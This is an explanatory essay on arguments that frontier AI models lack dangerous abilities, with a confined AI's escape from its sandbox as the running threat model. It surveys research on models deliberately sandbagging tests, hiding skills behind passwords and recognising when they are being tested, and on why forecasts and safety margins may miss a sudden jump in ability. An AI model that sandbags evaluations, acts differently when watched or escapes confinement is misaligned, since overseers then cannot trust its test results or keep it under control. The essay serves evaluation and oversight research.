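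A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one for AI. In it, the developer sets red lines for dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model doesn't cross them. This is an argument from inability, because the developer is claiming the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

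*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives such an argument for hacking. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test can settle each one. The last column of the table adapts these steps to a confined AI.

| Step | Hacking template | Version for a confined AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack | Running the model creates no unacceptable risk of escape |
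| Way it could go wrong | The model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit faults in critical infrastructure | The model finds and exploits a fault in its sandbox |
| Stand-in task | Hacking-competition problems | Finding faults in a copy of the sandbox |
| Evidence | With the model's help, the non-expert still scores below a cybersecurity apprentice | The model scores well below the level that escape requires |

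Developers start with the easiest ways to cause harm, since a model that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones. They can't list kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. That works less well for a confined AI, because its escape might be the first new kind of attack.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. This would matter because an argument that needs five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, has only a 77 percent chance of being sound.

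Any argument from inability depends on the assumptions that the tests bring out what the model can do and that nothing large changes between one test and the next. The template supports the first assumption partly by relying on the second. A model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues answer that fine-tuning should expose this, since a model could resist it only after a sudden jump in ability. They treat steady trends across a family of models as some evidence against such jumps. If jumps do happen, both assumptions are in doubt.

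### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, bases its argument about biological weapons on what the model can't do. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

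Developers have had to greatly narrow the claim that their models can't hack, because frontier models now break into hardened networks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could set the threshold for inability at the level of an apprentice. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says only that it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) acknowledges that the model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, which left the company to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's February assessment of whether its models could automate research also relied on staff impressions. Its conclusion rested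 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Persuasion is no easier to rule out. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk from manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and its targets were simulated people. A developer arguing that a confined model couldn't talk its way out would have the same difficulty.

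### Do tests bring out what a model can do?

In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues showed that a model can have an ability before any ordinary prompt reveals it. They trained small image-generating models on pictures of simple objects that varied independently in properties such as colour and size. The training pictures might include large red, large blue and small red objects, but never small blue ones. At many points during training, they asked the models for the missing combination.

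At first the models failed to produce the right picture when prompted. But for part of that time, the researchers could get it by adjusting the model's internal representation of the prompt. The model could already vary colour and size separately, but prompts did not yet trigger that ability. Anyone testing it with prompts alone would have thought the ability appeared later than it did. The models were small, the pictures were simple, and the researchers knew which concepts to look for, whereas an overseer testing for an unforeseen skill would not.

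Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied a harder case in the same year by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the hidden skill fully without the password. It could also unlock other hidden skills, even those behind different passwords.

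This helps testers only if someone can write the examples, and nobody can if the model's hidden skill exceeds that of every human expert. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often worked without examples, as long as the testers could score the model's answers. But a model that sandbagged consistently might never produce a success to reinforce.

In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made models that were harder to unlock by hiding their skills with circuit breaking, one of the defences researchers had tried on the filtered biology models. Prompting could still recover the skills on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked.

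Jordan Taylor and colleagues then set up a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. However, an overseer may not need to know why a model improved, because an argument from inability depends on the score after training.

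All these researchers hid the skills themselves, so they knew what full performance looked like, but developers testing a new model don't. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that late in testing it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results also showed that two memory settings nearly tripled one model's score.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal workings. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The tests measured behaviour rather than ability, so these results aren't evidence of sandbagging. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or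 no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a reassuring result.

### Can anyone forecast the next model?

Even if tests of the current model are sound, developers still need to know how different the next one will be. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

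In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way to get some warning. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller size, so they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data to estimate how large a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning. They tried this on four standard tests that larger open models could already pass, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

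Four times the training computation is only about nine months ahead at the recent rate of growth. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses data from Epoch AI to show that training computation has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. The method also needs training examples of the skill, so it can't predict a skill that nobody has thought to test.

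Yangjun Ruan and colleagues avoided training new models altogether. In 2024 they took the published scores of about 100 public models and reduced them to a few underlying measures of ability. Within a family of models, these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. If we write *S* for a single such measure, the predicted score on a new task follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta S)}}$$

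The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to weaker models. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge unpredictably followed such curves. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent.

Kearns argues that the main measure extracted this way is mostly a stand-in for model size, and that it fits the tests used too closely. His own statistical model, which separates size from ability, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately. If the measure mostly tracks size, it will miss a model that is unusually good at hacking for its size because of how its developers trained it.

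Forecasts are also least precise when a skill is just beginning to appear, which is when overseers need them most. Suppose a model solves 2 of 100 problems. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7 percent. On the curve above, the distance from a success rate *p* to an even chance of success is

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 6.0 at the bottom of that range and 2.6 at the top. If each tenfold increase in computation covers 2 units of this distance, the model needs between 20 and 1,000 times as much computation to reach an even chance. At the historical rate of growth, that could take anywhere from a year and a half to more than three and a half years. A test with thousands of problems would narrow the range, but such tests are expensive when each problem is a long attack.

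Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a 2024 follow-up to their work on mirages. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and no other option more than 0.1, so it passes. A larger model gives the right answer 0.3 but a wrong one 0.35, so it fails, even though it is more confident in the right answer. To forecast the score, researchers would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with model size. Across 12 tests and five families of models, Schaeffer's team found that each step in converting probabilities to a score weakened the relationship with scale.

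In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues checked how often forecasts of this kind work by reanalysing published data on how scores on particular tasks change as pretraining improves. They found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. On other tasks, scores were erratic, got worse with scale or jumped. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

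That figure doesn't mean that 61 percent of dangerous abilities will come as a surprise, because many of the tasks were small academic tests and the models were much smaller than today's. Forecasts of broad ability have done better. For example, the trend in hacking skill pointed to exploit abilities like those of Mythos Preview, but about seven months later than they arrived. A developer can therefore expect models to get better at hacking overall, but can't be confident about when one will first manage a particular attack.

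### Would biology tests catch a step change?

Biology isn't an escape skill, but it is the area where developers still argue most fully that their models lack a dangerous ability. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the company's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Teams of experts had used the model to draw up plans, and no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

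Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but cautioned against too much confidence in the method. He argues that scores rise a little with each model and that one day someone will find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold.

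Anthropic's earlier account of its methods contains a good reply. Its human trials for Mythos Preview could have measured performance well above the model's level. Every plan from participants using the model had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. The experts also identified weaknesses, such as poor judgment about which ideas were practical, and a model that overcame them should do visibly better. Anthropic also tests several versions during training, looks at the trend and reports the highest score from its automated tests. When it released Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, Anthropic described its conclusion as somewhat uncertain and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

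This reply is fairly convincing about catching a step change before release, but Mowshowitz wants warning before one happens. The human trials are also slow. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the final version was similar. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive tests. If a large improvement came late in training, when the model already had the maximum score on the automated tests, the comparison could fail to show it.

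Developers of a confined AI may have no release date to work towards. They can test the AI only after training at least part of it, so the confinement must already be strong enough for whatever abilities they find.

### How large a margin is enough?

Without a reliable forecast, developers can test often and stop well short of the danger. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective computation, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware. It would also test every three months, to allow for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed to make its tests sensitive enough to give warning while a model's effective computation was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level.

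We can check whether a margin like this is large enough. Let *M* be the margin, *G* the growth between tests, and *E* the improvement from tools or prompting that the tests missed, all as multiples of training computation. The margin is sufficient if

$$M > G \times E$$

If the tests miss nothing, *E* is 1, and a margin of 6 covers growth of 4. But in 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed, such as better prompting and access to tools, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. If the tests missed one such improvement, the margin would have to exceed 20. Developers can reduce *E* by testing a confined model with the best tools and memory they might ever give it.

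A margin of this kind works only if skill grows fairly steadily with computation. If the skill depends on a single idea, a model might show no sign of it at a sixth of the dangerous level of computation.

In practice, judgement now matters more than fixed multiples. Under the version of the policy that applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and has to update its analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly, and it reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The August risk report describes updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Revising a threshold can make it clearer, but a margin offers little protection if the threshold can move as models approach it.

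It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for skill at automated research. This skill matters for confinement because an AI that is good at AI research could help to improve itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, after seeing extensive private data.

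In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI had sped up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With that much uncertainty, a threshold of 2 can't give a clear warning.

Models can change quickly during such a delay. By 23 September, three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card came out, METR (2026) had concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

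*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, suggests that developers commit in advance to warning levels below the final threshold. Partial success would then be enough to trigger stronger precautions, and the developer would have to justify not taking them. When the final threshold is the only one, any missing piece is a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. For a confined AI, a warning level could be completing each step of an escape route separately, or completing the whole route with one hint.

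They would also need to repeat the tests whenever the system changed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies require recurring tests of the frontier systems they buy, and reassessment after any material change in performance. A new tool or set of documents could cause such a change in a confined AI.
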